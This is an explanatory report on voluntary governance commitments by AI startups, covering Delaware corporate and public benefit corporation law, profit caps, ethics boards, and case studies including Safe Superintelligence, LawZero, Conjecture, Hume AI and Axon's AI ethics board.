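# Voluntary governance commitments by AI startups, and whether they constrain behaviour

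## How a startup is controlled, and what a voluntary commitment changes

A voluntary governance commitment is a limit that a company places on its own conduct without being legally required to. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, put a nonprofit in charge of its business and for some years capped what investors could earn. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, lets a trust with no financial stake in the company elect part of its board. Smaller firms have refused venture capital, reserved board seats for people responsible for upholding the company's mission, or set up committees that may object to the company's plans. AI startups usually adopt these limits because they expect profit to conflict with safety or the public interest at some point, and want the limits in place before it does.

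Whether such an arrangement holds depends on who can force a company to act. Most American startups are corporations formed under Delaware law. The state has a specialist business court, the Court of Chancery, and is also the legal home of about two thirds of the largest American companies.

### Shares, votes and board seats

A startup raises money by selling shares. Each share is a slice of ownership and normally carries one vote, although under the Delaware Code a company's charter (its founding legal document) may give some shares more votes and others fewer. Shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and makes the biggest decisions. Holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove directors, with or without a reason. The Delaware General Assembly's *Chapter 437*, an act that amended the rules on boards, allows a charter to let one class of shares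 elect particular directors. Venture investors rely on such provisions for their board seats, and so does Anthropic's trust.

Founders own nearly all of a startup at first. Venture capital funds then buy newly created shares over several rounds, and each round reduces the existing shareholders' percentage. Founders who sell a fifth of the company in each of four rounds keep about 41% of it. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss's law review article on these commitments, describes how control also shifts towards investors. The fund that leads a round usually takes a board seat. The board starts with only founders, then splits evenly between founders and investors, often with a tie-breaker acceptable to both, and in later years the investors may have a majority. Investors also negotiate vetoes, which let them block a new financing round or a dividend long before they can outvote the founders.

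Investors' shares pay out differently from founders' shares. Suppose a fund pays $10 million for 20% of a company. If the company later sells for $30 million, the fund can take back its $10 million before the founders receive anything, rather than the $6 million that 20% of the price would give it. If the company sells for $500 million, the fund gives up that priority, converts its holding into common shares and collects $100 million. Venture funds depend on the second kind of outcome because most startups fail, and the few great successes have to cover the losses on the others.

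### What directors owe to shareholders

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must try to maximise its long-term value for the shareholders. They may look after employees, customers or the public, but only as a means to that end. When a board sells control of the company, its duty narrows to getting shareholders the best price reasonably available, a standard courts have applied since a 1986 case about the cosmetics company Revlon.

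In everyday business, the duty leaves directors wide discretion. Under the business judgment rule, judges will not second-guess informed directors who have no personal conflict, unless the directors acted in bad faith or made a decision no rational person could defend. A board that delays a product for safety testing can almost always argue that an accident would have cost more than the delay. Weiss adds that venture investors very rarely sue founders, because a reputation for suing would lose them future deals.

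Boards reach a legal limit when they openly put something else above shareholder value. Variant's *AI Governance*, an essay by a venture fund with an obvious interest in the subject, describes the 2010 Craigslist case. The founders of the classified-ads site had set up a legal defence against eBay, a minority shareholder, to keep the site as it was. The Court of Chancery struck the defence down, holding that directors of a for-profit company could not protect a "culture" at shareholders' expense.

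### Power without a vote

Much of the power over a startup isn't set out in its charter. Venture funds invest in stages, so a company that is running out of cash has to keep asking them for more, and if its existing investors decline, new ones take the refusal as a warning. AI companies also need a lot of computing power, which they often get from the same large technology firms that invest in them. Founders and staff have leverage too, because they can leave. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back five days later, after almost all the employees had threatened to quit.

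Weiss uses a numerical example to show that good motives on the board are not enough when somebody else has the leverage to shut the company down. In the example, a startup is controlled by directors who care only about the good of society. Its product would be worth 5 to society as it stands, and 15 with an extra safety feature. An investor threatens to cut off the money unless the company releases the product at once. Closing down would be worth 0, so the directors release the version worth 5. Society loses 10 even though the directors acted as well-meaning people should. If the unfinished product were worth minus 5, they would let the company close, and society would lose the safe version, worth 5, that they could have finished with more time.

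### Where each kind of commitment acts

Investors buy shares, which give them votes to elect the directors, and the directors make decisions under a legal duty. Each kind of commitment changes a different step in this process.

| Commitment | What the company does | Link it alters |
|---|---|---|
| Doing without investors | Lives on revenue, donations or the founders' own money | Nobody acquires shares, votes or vetoes in return for funding |
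| Profit cap | Sets a ceiling on what investors or staff may earn | The payoff from a share; the votes stay where they were |
| Founder control | Gives founders extra votes or most of the board seats | The tie between money invested and votes |
| Public benefit corporation (PBC) status | Names a public benefit in its charter | The duty that directors owe |
| Mission directors or a trust | Reserves board seats, or the right to fill them, for people who answer to the mission | Who chooses the directors |
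| Ethics board | Has a committee, usually of outsiders, advise or rule on uses of its technology | The step from a management decision to a product or contract |
| Disclosure committee | Authorises a body to publish safety or ethical concerns about the company | What customers, investors and regulators learn |

Doing without investors is the strongest measure, because it removes the people who would apply the pressure. But a startup can still face pressure from suppliers of computing power and from staff who could earn more elsewhere. A company that trains the largest models may also need investors' money.

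Founder control is an unusual commitment because it binds the investors but not the founder. Variant gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who holds about 13% of Meta's equity but a majority of its votes. In 2024, most outside shareholders backed a proposal to strengthen the role of the board's lead independent director, but his votes alone defeated it. A founder with this much voting power can protect the company's mission for as long as he believes in it.

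A trust or foundation can hold a larger share of a company's votes than of its equity. The foundation behind the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk has about 77% of the votes and 28% of the equity, and its own rules forbid it to sell the controlling shares. An ethics board's power depends almost entirely on whether its members can block a decision or only comment on it, since management can ignore advice. A disclosure committee cannot block decisions either, so it can only influence them by making them embarrassing or expensive.

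### A profit cap in numbers

A profit cap limits what an investor may take out, usually to a multiple of the sum invested, and sends the excess elsewhere. OpenAI capped its first outside investors at 100 times their investment. With the same cap, the fund that paid $10 million for 20% of a company could collect up to $1 billion. If no later round diluted its stake, the company would have to be worth $5 billion before the cap took effect. If the fund made 20 times its investment, it would collect $200 million, the same as without a cap. In Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure* (early 2025), the law professor Michael Dorff called a hundredfold return exceptional and doubted that such a cap could deter investors.

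So a cap must be fairly low to change anyone's behaviour, and a low cap has side effects. Weiss works through a company worth $100 million with two equal owners, each of whom can veto safety decisions. The managers propose a safety feature. There is an even chance that it raises the company's value to $120 million, by heading off lawsuits, and an even chance that development costs drag the value down to $90 million. On average the company gains $5 million. An owner without a cap expects to gain $2.5 million and votes in favour. The other owner's position depends on the cap:

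- With a cap of $500 million, the owner never reaches it and votes in favour for the same reason.
- With a cap of $50 million, the owner gets $50 million if things go well and $45 million if they go badly, an average of $47.5 million. That is $2.5 million less than before, so the owner has a financial reason to veto the safety feature.
- With a cap of $5 million, the owner receives $5 million whatever happens. Even a slight concern for the public is then enough to win the vote.

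A cap close to what an investor expects to earn can make that investor more cautious about money and less willing to pay for safety.

A cap on share profits also doesn't limit the other benefits investors receive. Large technology companies often invest in AI startups to get early access to the technology or to sell them computing services. Deals that included a corporate investor accounted for 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI startups in 2023, up to mid-October. In a survey of 79 corporate venture arms that Weiss cites, only 11% ranked financial returns above strategic aims. A cap matters little to investors like these. It may matter more to ordinary venture funds, which depend on rare, very large successes, and to employees who accepted lower salaries in exchange for shares.

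### What Delaware law requires of a public benefit corporation

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company in nearly every respect. It can pay dividends, raise venture capital and list on a stock exchange. Delaware introduced the form in 2013, and both Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm now use it. The rules are in a few short sections of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter.

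The charter must name at least one specific public benefit. In running the company, directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people its conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. The statute does not rank the three or set a minimum weight for any of them.

A safe harbour protects directors when they make decisions involving this balance. The law treats them as having met their duties to the company and its shareholders if the decision was informed and disinterested, and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company does not by itself make a director conflicted about the balance, unless it would do so in an ordinary corporation, so a founder with a fortune in company stock may still count as disinterested when weighing profit against the public interest. Where there is no conflict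 of interest, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under the rules that shield directors from paying damages, unless the charter provides otherwise.

At least once every two years, the company must give its shareholders a statement on how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement covers the board's objectives, the standards the board chose for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and the board's assessment of its own results. The statute does not require more frequent statements, publication or an outside standard, though the company's charter or bylaws may. Some press accounts wrongly describe the statement as an annual public report.

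Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they must own at least 2% of the shares, individually or together, on the day they file. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Shareholders in a private PBC worth $10 billion would therefore need $200 million of stock between them to sue, but only $2 million if the company were listed. Directors owe no duty to members of the public merely because those people have an interest in the public benefit, so the people the mission is supposed to serve cannot bring this claim.

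Ending the status is easy by comparison. The board proposes a charter amendment, which under the Delaware Code needs a majority of the outstanding voting shares and a majority of any class entitled to a separate vote. Shareholders cannot start the process themselves, according to Open Casebook, an online law textbook. The threshold was two thirds until 2020, when it was cut to a simple majority (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2020). Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware's Status* (2020) explains that some companies had avoided the form because they feared the higher threshold would make investors worry about exiting their investment. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, dropped a similar status in Nevada within about a year of taking it.

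A company can write a higher threshold into its charter, but few do. A 2024 study by the law professor Jens Dammann, cited by Variant, looked at all nineteen PBCs then trading on American markets and found that only four required more than a simple majority to weaken the mission. Thirteen of the others required a larger vote to change other parts of the charter, so they knew how to write such a clause. The wording also matters. The advertising company The Trade Desk had a two-thirds rule in its charter, but the Court of Chancery let it move its legal home to Nevada on a simple majority because the rule did not mention such a move. Putting the mission's rights in a separate class of shares gives stronger protection, because the company cannot amend its charter to remove those rights without that class's consent.

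### The first court decision

For thirteen years no Delaware court ruled on what duties directors of a PBC owe, until Vice Chancellor Cook (2026) did so on July 29 in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, and did not involve AI.

In January 2025 MPower was about to fall below the $17 million in cash that its loan agreements required. Two funds that already held nearly $109 million of its debt and about a quarter of its shares offered to lend it new money in exchange for the right to convert the old debt into shares at $2.25 each. The last financing round, in 2021, had valued a share at $15.50. Conversion would raise the two funds' stake to nearly 85%. A committee of three independent directors hired advisers, looked for better offers and then accepted the funds' offer. Shareholders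 with more than half the stock had objected and asked for a vote, but it never took place. The deal also gave the funds the right to appoint seven directors and to veto new shares, new debt, mergers, changes to the company's governing documents and the hiring or firing of managers.

Some of the diluted shareholders sued, arguing that the committee should have searched harder for a better deal. Cook held that the duty to obtain the best price cannot apply to directors whom the statute requires to balance three interests. He left open whether judges should still examine a sale of control more closely than an everyday decision, by asking whether the directors' balancing was reasonable, because the safe harbour decided the case. The plaintiffs conceded that the committee was independent, and their complaint dealt only with the price. They later argued that the committee had done no balancing,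 but Cook answered that they had pleaded no facts to support this and had never used their right to request the company's records.

Lawyers read the decision as favourable to directors. Greco and Guarnera (2026) concluded in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* that the safe harbour works as a business judgment rule written into statute, and advised boards to record in their minutes that they had considered all three interests. The law firm Wilson Sonsini expected significant protection for boards that are well informed and have no conflicts of interest.

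Under the ruling, a PBC's board may turn down the highest bidder if it distrusts what the bidder would do. Weiss is probably right that an ordinary corporation gives directors almost as much room in everyday decisions, so the PBC form makes the clearest difference in a sale of control. But the ruling doesn't require a board to refuse, and the same safe harbour would protect directors who weighed the mission and then took the highest bid. At MPower it protected a committee that handed control to the lenders, and the students whom the company exists to serve had no part in the case. A higher court could still rule differently.

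### Four questions to ask of any commitment

Since the label on a commitment reveals so little, it is more useful to ask the same things about each one.

1. Who holds the power? The answer should name the people who can block a decision or replace the directors, and also whoever could starve the company of money, computing power or staff.
2. Who can enforce the commitment? For PBC status it is shareholders above the threshold. For a promise on a website it may be nobody.
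3. Who can remove it? Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, had an independent board with authority over its social mission for twenty-five years after Unilever bought it. According to Variant, the wording of that authority survived when Unilever spun the business off in 2025, but the new parent company removed the independent directors who held it. That dispute is still in court.
4. Has it ever changed a decision? The evidence to look for is a release that the company delayed, a contract it refused or an offer it turned down, at some cost to itself, when it would otherwise have gone ahead.

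## Midjourney, LawZero, Conjecture and Safe Superintelligence: avoiding investors or denying them control

A startup can avoid giving investors votes and vetoes by funding itself from customers' payments, as the image generator Midjourney does, or from donations, as the research nonprofit LawZero does. Conjecture and Safe Superintelligence, two companies whose founders wanted to work on AI safety, took investors' money but tried to limit their influence. Conjecture's founders kept voting control, and Safe Superintelligence promised to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI that outperforms experts in nearly every field.

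### Midjourney: customers instead of investors

Midjourney makes pictures from written descriptions. David Holz founded it without venture capital, and the company describes itself as self-funded. Subscriptions pay for it, and Holz said in 2022 that it was already profitable. Few AI companies could fund themselves this way, because the largest language models cost far more to train than an image generator.

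Midjourney's independence from investors did not determine how it would treat other people's work. Disney and Universal sued it in a federal court in Los Angeles in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery followed in September. The studios accuse Midjourney of training its models on their films and selling subscribers pictures of characters such as Darth Vader and Batman. Disney and Universal allege that it had $300 million in revenue in 2024 and ignored their requests to stop. Midjourney answered that training on copyrighted works is fair use, an exception in American copyright law.

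The lawsuits' claims are unproven, and Midjourney may have acted legally. But a company funded by subscriptions has a direct financial reason to give subscribers the characters they ask for. Investors might have made Midjourney more careful, since a large damages award would reduce their returns and they often examine legal risks before investing.

Holz also has wide freedom to decide what the service will draw. In 2022 he defended a ban on images of China's leader, Xi Jinping, by telling users that access for people in China mattered more than users' ability to make satire. An investor-controlled board might have made the same choice for commercial reasons.

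Midjourney discloses little about its models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by university researchers, scores companies on what they disclose about their models, including risks and safeguards. In the 2025 index, Midjourney and xAI shared the lowest score, 14 out of 100, while IBM scored 95. Midjourney broke no commitment, because it had never promised to put safety first. It had avoided pressure from investors but had not adopted any standard for how to use that freedom.

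### LawZero: donations instead of investors

Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and Turing Award winner, started LawZero in 2025 to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system that answers questions and shows its reasoning but does not act on its own. Other companies could use it to check what their more autonomous systems are about to do. According to The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems*, Bengio chose a nonprofit to protect the research from market and government pressure, and doubted that commercial labs such as OpenAI would keep to their original missions.

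A nonprofit has no shareholders, so nobody can buy a majority of it or demand a return, but it still needs money. LawZero began with nearly $30 million from donors including the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype. At the launch, when LawZero had about 15 staff, Axios' *AI pioneer Bengio launches $30M nonprofit to rethink safety* reported that Bengio expected this to pay for the basic research for about 18 months, or until about the end of 2026. That is roughly $20 million a year.

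Axios warned that LawZero might struggle to raise larger sums. Bengio disagreed because he thought more funders now understood the risks, and he named governments as possible backers. Government funding could conflict with his aim of keeping government pressure out, since a ministry that pays half the budget can decline to renew its grant. A foundation could do the same. But donors, unlike investors, can't make money by pushing LawZero to release something early.

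A small budget also limits what LawZero can build. OpenAI began as a nonprofit too, and turned to investors when it wanted far more capital than its donors were providing. LawZero can avoid doing the same as long as its research does not require training models on the scale of the leading companies. But it then has to persuade those companies to use what it makes.

### Conjecture: investors without control

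Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in London in 2022 to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They made it a for-profit company, took outside investment, and planned to train and study state-of-the-art models without advancing the frontier of AI capabilities.

Readers of the launch announcement asked how the founders could promise to stay in control. The founders replied that they held a supermajority of the voting shares and fully controlled the board, and that they intended to keep both for as long as possible, preferably indefinitely. They had no plans to take the company public, but had told their investors that they never wanted to give up control even if they did.

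One reader had also asked whether shareholders could sue if Conjecture acted against their financial interests. The founders answered by discussing votes and board seats, which don't protect against a lawsuit. Craigslist's founders could outvote eBay, but eBay still won in court. The promise also doesn't bind Conjecture's founders, who are free to sell their shares or issue new ones.

Conjecture's work has changed several times since then. It began with research into how language models work internally. In 2023 it set out a plan called Cognitive Emulation and released Verbalize, a commercial speech-to-text tool. A roadmap from late 2024 proposed "cognitive software", in which programmers would build AI applications from parts they can inspect and control. In October 2026, Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* still described Conjecture as an alignment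 research startup. Singh explained Cognitive Emulation as a design meant to limit what an AI system can do and make it reason in ways people can follow.

The company went into commercial products, but it kept returning to the problem it was founded to solve and did not become a rival to the largest labs. No public dispute with an investor has tested whether the founders' control would hold.

### Safe Superintelligence: investors without products

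Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and took part in the board's attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. In June 2024 he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross, who had led AI projects at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. On its website, SSI commits itself to "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" and says its business model insulates safety, security and progress from short-term commercial pressures.

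The website does not explain what that business model is. Hetzner (2024) noted in Fortune that, at its launch, the company did not say how its investors would earn a return or whether it would cap their profits. SSI made a more precise promise about products, saying it would release none until it had developed superintelligence, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer's Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which drew on Wall Street Journal reporting. Outsiders can check whether SSI keeps this promise but cannot enforce it.

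Investors have been generous all the same. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), an analysis by a forecasting company, lists three rounds:

- In September 2024, SSI raised $1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion.
- In April 2025, it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, in a round led by the venture firm Greenoaks.
- In July 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia invested. The companies did not disclose the sum, but Bloomberg put it at $5 billion, as Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever's AI venture* reported.

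The total of about $8 billion is more than 250 times what LawZero started with.

SSI has no customers, but it depends on suppliers. Alphabet and Nvidia had both invested by April 2025, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*, and that month Alphabet's cloud business announced it would sell SSI access to its AI chips. The 2026 deal tied SSI more closely to Nvidia. NVIDIA (2026) said that access to its newest systems would let SSI increase its computing power tenfold. Before the deal, SSI let Nvidia see research that it shows to almost nobody. The two companies will work together on Nvidia's present and future computing platforms.

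Nvidia has less reason than an ordinary venture fund to demand an early release from SSI, because it can earn money when SSI buys more chips, whether or not SSI ever sells a product. But it does have a reason to favour ever larger training runs. SSI says its safety work must always stay ahead of its systems' abilities, and a tenfold increase in computing power could make that harder.

#### The offer from Meta

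Meta's 2025 offer to buy SSI tested the promise. Sutskever later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he turned down the offer, which came while SSI was raising money at a $32 billion valuation. Gross, then the chief executive, "in some sense said yes", as Sutskever put it, and left for Meta on June 29, 2025. Sutskever became chief executive, Levy became president, and Sutskever told staff and investors that SSI would remain independent, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says, "We have the compute, we have the team"*.

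This refusal is the best evidence from the four organisations that a founder would give up money to keep a company on its course. A sale would probably have made Sutskever very rich at once, and would have given SSI's research to a company that competes to release products. But SSI has published no rule that required him to refuse, and it might accept the next offer if he left or changed his mind. Gross's departure also points to a gap in any takeover defence, because a rival that can't buy the company can still hire the people who run it.

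#### Has SSI kept its promise?

By autumn 2026, FutureSearch found that SSI, with roughly 50 employees, had released no model, product or research paper in more than two years. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides is one of those investors, said a first model was days away, but no launch followed. FutureSearch then cut its estimate of the chance that SSI would release or announce anything in 2026 from 38% to 8%, and gave a 42% chance that it would still have shown nothing by the end of 2028.

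Sutskever's commitment to the plan has weakened, however. When Patel asked him in November 2025 whether SSI still meant to go straight to superintelligence, he answered "Maybe". He still saw value in staying out of what he called the rat race, because companies that compete in the market have to make difficult trade-offs. But he gave two reasons the plan might change. Superintelligence might take a long time (he guessed that an AI able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away), and the public benefits from seeing powerful AI at work, since people find it hard to imagine from descriptions alone. He said he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually and in advance, which might affect SSI's plans.

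Patel also argued that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer largely because people used them, found faults and fixed them, and he saw no reason why AI should be different. Sutskever replied that even a company going straight to superintelligence would release it in stages.

If SSI launches a product next year, it could say that it did so for safety. That might well be true, but an early release would also bring in revenue and please investors, and Sutskever would be the one to judge which reason mattered most. A firmer commitment would have specified in advance what could justify a change of plan and given someone else a say in the decision.

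The promise has also been fairly easy to keep, because investors in research-first AI startups like SSI have been willing to wait. Singh cites a count by The Economist of 29 such startups, founded over two years, which had together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35% had released anything commercial. SSI may have released no product out of restraint, or simply because it has nothing ready to sell. The promise will be harder to keep once SSI has a system that customers would pay for, or if its money runs short.

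### Should safety work take venture money?

The four organisations reflect a wider disagreement among people who work on AI safety. Some want many more venture-backed safety companies, while others think venture money tends to turn them into ordinary AI companies.

One argument for taking venture money is that investors can provide far more than donors, and faster. Flapping Airplanes, a young AI research company, raised $180 million in a single round, comparable to what some of the largest funders of AI safety give away in a year. A company can also offer its staff shares, which a nonprofit can't, and its products can reach businesses that would never read a research paper. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Ralston points to air travel and cybersecurity as industries in which safety made growth possible because customers needed to trust the product. He used to run the startup accelerator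 Y Combinator and now runs a fund that invests in safety companies, so he has a financial interest in this argument.

Supporters also see revenue as a useful check, because a company finds out fairly quickly if nobody wants its product, while a nonprofit can spend years on the wrong problem if its funders like the work.

Critics worry most about the first months, when governance can fail without anyone acting in bad faith. Founders have very little time, and a prototype seems more urgent than a board whose members care about the mission, so they put governance off. If the prototype succeeds, they have even less time. They hire people to meet demand, the new staff care more about making the product powerful than safe, and the culture changes before anyone has written down what the company must not do. By then investors may hold vetoes.

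The way venture funds make money adds to the problem. Most safety startups are unlikely to grow large enough to go public, so their investors' best hope is often a sale to a big AI company that needs alignment expertise. A startup that hopes for such a sale has a reason to keep its findings secret, even though safety research does the most good when everyone can use it. A fund can also survive the failure of most of its companies, while a founder who takes the same risks could lose their only company and its mission.

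Supporters reply that nonprofits also drift, towards whatever grantmakers and academic conferences reward, and that they often depend on a handful of donors. They also doubt that safety startups drift as often as critics believe. The most common example is Anthropic, which started as a safety company and now builds some of the most powerful models, though supporters point out that its position has also given it influence over how governments use AI. A few well-known cases can't establish how often safety startups drift, and neither side has a systematic count.

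The two camps largely agree that founders should put the mission into binding documents before they take money, for instance by forming a public benefit corporation, and should be wary of a co-founder who is evasive about doing so. Public benefit corporation status is a modest protection by itself because shareholders can easily drop it. Some nonprofits that later became companies, including Apollo Research, have looked for stronger protections.

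Much of the remaining disagreement is about who pays for safety. Ralston's portfolio includes a company that protects small businesses from cyberattacks and another that develops insurance standards for AI agents. Their customers pay to avoid their own losses, so a better product earns more money. But when an AI system endangers people who aren't its maker's customers, the safest decision may be to sell nothing. Ralston concedes that profit alone is unlikely to deal with the gravest dangers, such as misaligned systems that threaten human survival, and calls for public investment and international cooperation. Venture money is therefore much better suited to a company that sells protection than to one that may have to hold back its most valuable product.

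## Mauhn, Hume AI and Axon: ethics boards and the power to object in public

Some technology companies have set up ethics boards so that outsiders can help them decide when to hold back their most valuable product. Most of these boards can only give advice. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) identifies only one that can make binding decisions, Meta's Oversight Board, which can overturn the company's rulings on what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Members of other boards can try to persuade managers in private. If that fails, they can object in public, unless they have promised the company not to.

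Mauhn, a very small AI research company, wrote its ethics board into its founding documents. Hume AI, which makes software that detects emotion in people's voices, had ties to a separate group that published ethical guidelines. Axon, which makes police equipment, let its board see products still in development. Axon is a large listed company rather than a startup, but its board left by far the fullest record of what happens when a company and its ethical advisers disagree.

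### Mauhn: an ethics board from the start

In July 2021 Mauhn was a team of three doing research towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle most intellectual tasks as well as a person. Its systems were still small networks that sorted inputs into categories, but it had already adopted a profit cap and an ethics board of people from outside the company. The board's legal structure was part of Mauhn's statutes, the equivalent of a Delaware charter. Every founder, investor and employee also had to sign a declaration of ethical commitment before starting to work with the company, as its founder explained in *Mauhn Releases AI Safety Documentation* (Severens, 2021).

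Severens acted early because, he argued, it is very hard to convince investors to accept a cap on profits once a company makes a lot of money. Before then, they are giving up only profits that may never come. Something similar probably holds for ethics boards, because a board that can block an existing product threatens income that people already count on. Severens considered the technical safety plan less urgent while the networks were so small, but thought the organisation's structure had to be right from the beginning.

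On the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, one commenter on Mauhn's announcement liked the attempt to lead by example but would never want to put so much responsibility on anything called an "Ethics Board". The commenter also asked whether governments or nonprofits might be better placed than a single company to steer AGI.

Severens replied that without a board, responsibility would fall either to the company, which was clearly not the safest option, or to legislators. He thought legislators tend to act only after the first accidents and write rules that are too general for companies with completely different algorithms. He argued that an ethics board could fit one company's technology and still be free of conflicts of interest. He agreed that it would be better for governments or nonprofits to develop AGI together, but he had found it much easier to raise money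 from investors.

Whether outsiders are free of conflicts depends on who appoints them, who pays them and who can dismiss them. Severens did not explain any of this in the announcement, or specify whether the board could stop a project, demand internal documents or publish a disagreement. It is unclear what became of Mauhn or whether its board ever had to rule on anything.

### Hume AI: guidelines from a separate group

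The Hume Initiative wrote guidelines for what it calls empathic AI, meaning any technology designed to respond to emotional cues. The Hume Initiative's *An initiative to steer the future of AI* lists the eleven members of its ethics committee, who included AI researchers, a psychologist, a privacy lawyer and Alan Cowen, the chief executive of Hume AI. The group saw promise in mental health apps and in digital assistants that adapt to a user's state of mind. It also feared that software able to read emotions would exploit people when they were most vulnerable, or help produce more convincing deepfakes.

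The committee started by agreeing on six principles, which The Hume Initiative's *Guiding Principles* sets out in full:

- Beneficence: developers should deploy an empathic technology only if its benefits substantially outweigh its costs to individuals and society. Both are measured in well-being, using what people report about their feelings and indirect signs such as their health.
- Emotional primacy: the technology should serve people's emotional well-being and not treat emotion as a means to something else. An app that learns to make users anxious because anxious people buy more would violate this principle.
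- Scientific legitimacy: claims about what a system can do, and about its costs and benefits, need support from rigorous research.
- Inclusivity: every demographic and cultural group should have access to the benefits without bearing extra costs. A system trained on one culture's expressions may misread another's, so developers have to test for this.
- Transparency: the people affected should have the information they need to make informed decisions about using the technology.
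- Consent: developers should deploy it only with the informed consent of those affected, who remain the best judges of whether it is good for them and may stop using it.

The other five principles derive from the first. The Hume Initiative's *Ethical Guidelines for Empathic AI* describes how the committee's experts then sorted a wide range of possible uses into two lists. The Initiative supports some uses, provided the developer follows the principles and properly reduces the risks, and says it will never support others. It expected both lists to grow as new applications appeared.

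These principles are more specific than many companies' ethics statements, and the second would rule out a common way of making money from apps. But The Hume Initiative only recommends its guidelines and invites supporters to add their names. A recommendation binds a company only if the company puts it into a contract or its own governing documents. Hume AI could enforce the guidelines against customers if it required them to comply, but that would give nobody the power to enforce them against Hume AI. Cowen's seat on the committee also made the Initiative less independent of Hume AI than their different names suggest. He knew the technology well, but he was helping to decide which uses of his own company's products were acceptable.

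In January 2026 Cowen left for Google DeepMind and took several key engineers with him. The move was part of a large licensing agreement, according to eWeek's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026), which relayed a report in Wired. None of the six principles covers licensing to another company or the departure of the people who built the technology. Google can choose to follow the guidelines, as any developer can. When Safe Superintelligence lost its chief executive to Meta in much the same way, the remaining founders could at least keep the company on its old course, but a set of principles has no staff to do that.

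### Axon: advisers with access to unreleased products

Axon makes the Taser, an electric-shock weapon that about 94% of American police agencies issue to officers, and is the country's largest producer of body cameras. In 2018 it set up an AI ethics board, which could advise on new products but not approve or reject them. By 2019 the board had eleven members, with backgrounds in policing, computer science, law and civil liberties. Axon chose the first members, and the board suggested later ones. Axon offered each member $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each of two annual meetings.

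*First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) describes in unusual detail how such a body works. Board members sent written questions to Axon's engineers and reported that they always got answers. Axon had also promised to involve them at the earliest possible stage of a new product, when the design is still easy to change. In early meetings Axon's presentations left little time for discussion, so the company began sending short videos in advance. Employees with ethical concerns could go to an ombudsperson on the board or to another inside the company.

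In exchange, members signed limited non-disclosure agreements. They could discuss and criticise a product freely once Axon had made it public, but needed Axon's permission to talk about anything it was developing or had dropped. Several civil rights advocates refused to join, partly because of these agreements. The members who did join thought the agreements made Axon's staff more candid, and noted that Axon had given permission every time a journalist's question touched on confidential matters.

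#### What the board changed

In its first major recommendation, in 2019, the board asked Axon not to develop face matching, which identifies people by comparing their faces with a database. It had concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify putting it on body cameras. Axon agreed, "given the current state of the technology", as *Axon AI Ethics Board* records. That paper is by the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school that provided the board's staff. The promise required fairly little change at the time, since Axon had told the board that nobody there was working on face matching for a product. Campaigners were also pressing technology companies to stop selling face recognition to the police, so the board was not the only source of pressure.

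Products that Axon was actually building provide better evidence. Axon accepted nearly all of the board's ethical recommendations on Fleet 3, its first product with automated licence plate recognition, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board 2020 End of Year Report*. It also withdrew a new tool for collecting data from social media. The advisory board had changed Axon's decisions, though the company's chief executive seems to have cared less about these two products than about the next one.

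#### The vote on armed drones

In 2021 Axon told the board that it planned to develop ION, a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot and fire remotely. The members spent more than a year on the plan and decided to consider only the use they found most persuasive, which was replacing a gun when officers face an armed person. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so officers in that situation often use a gun. A drone could bring the Taser close enough without putting an officer in danger, and might save the life of the person it was aimed at.

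They first designed the safest pilot they could think of, which *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes at length. A supervisor would have to unlock the weapon before each use. Police would need authorisation from elected legislators, and the public could see video of every incident. Axon could disable the device if a customer misused it.

Then they voted, by eight to four, against running even this pilot. The four in favour pointed out that American police had shot and killed more than a thousand people in the previous year, and thought the safeguards were good enough for a trial in a few cities. The majority doubted that the safeguards would work in actual policing. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies that vary widely in quality, courts rarely make officers pay for abuses, and officers dismissed by one agency often find work at another.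 A successful pilot would lead to sales well beyond the few agencies that Axon could vet closely.

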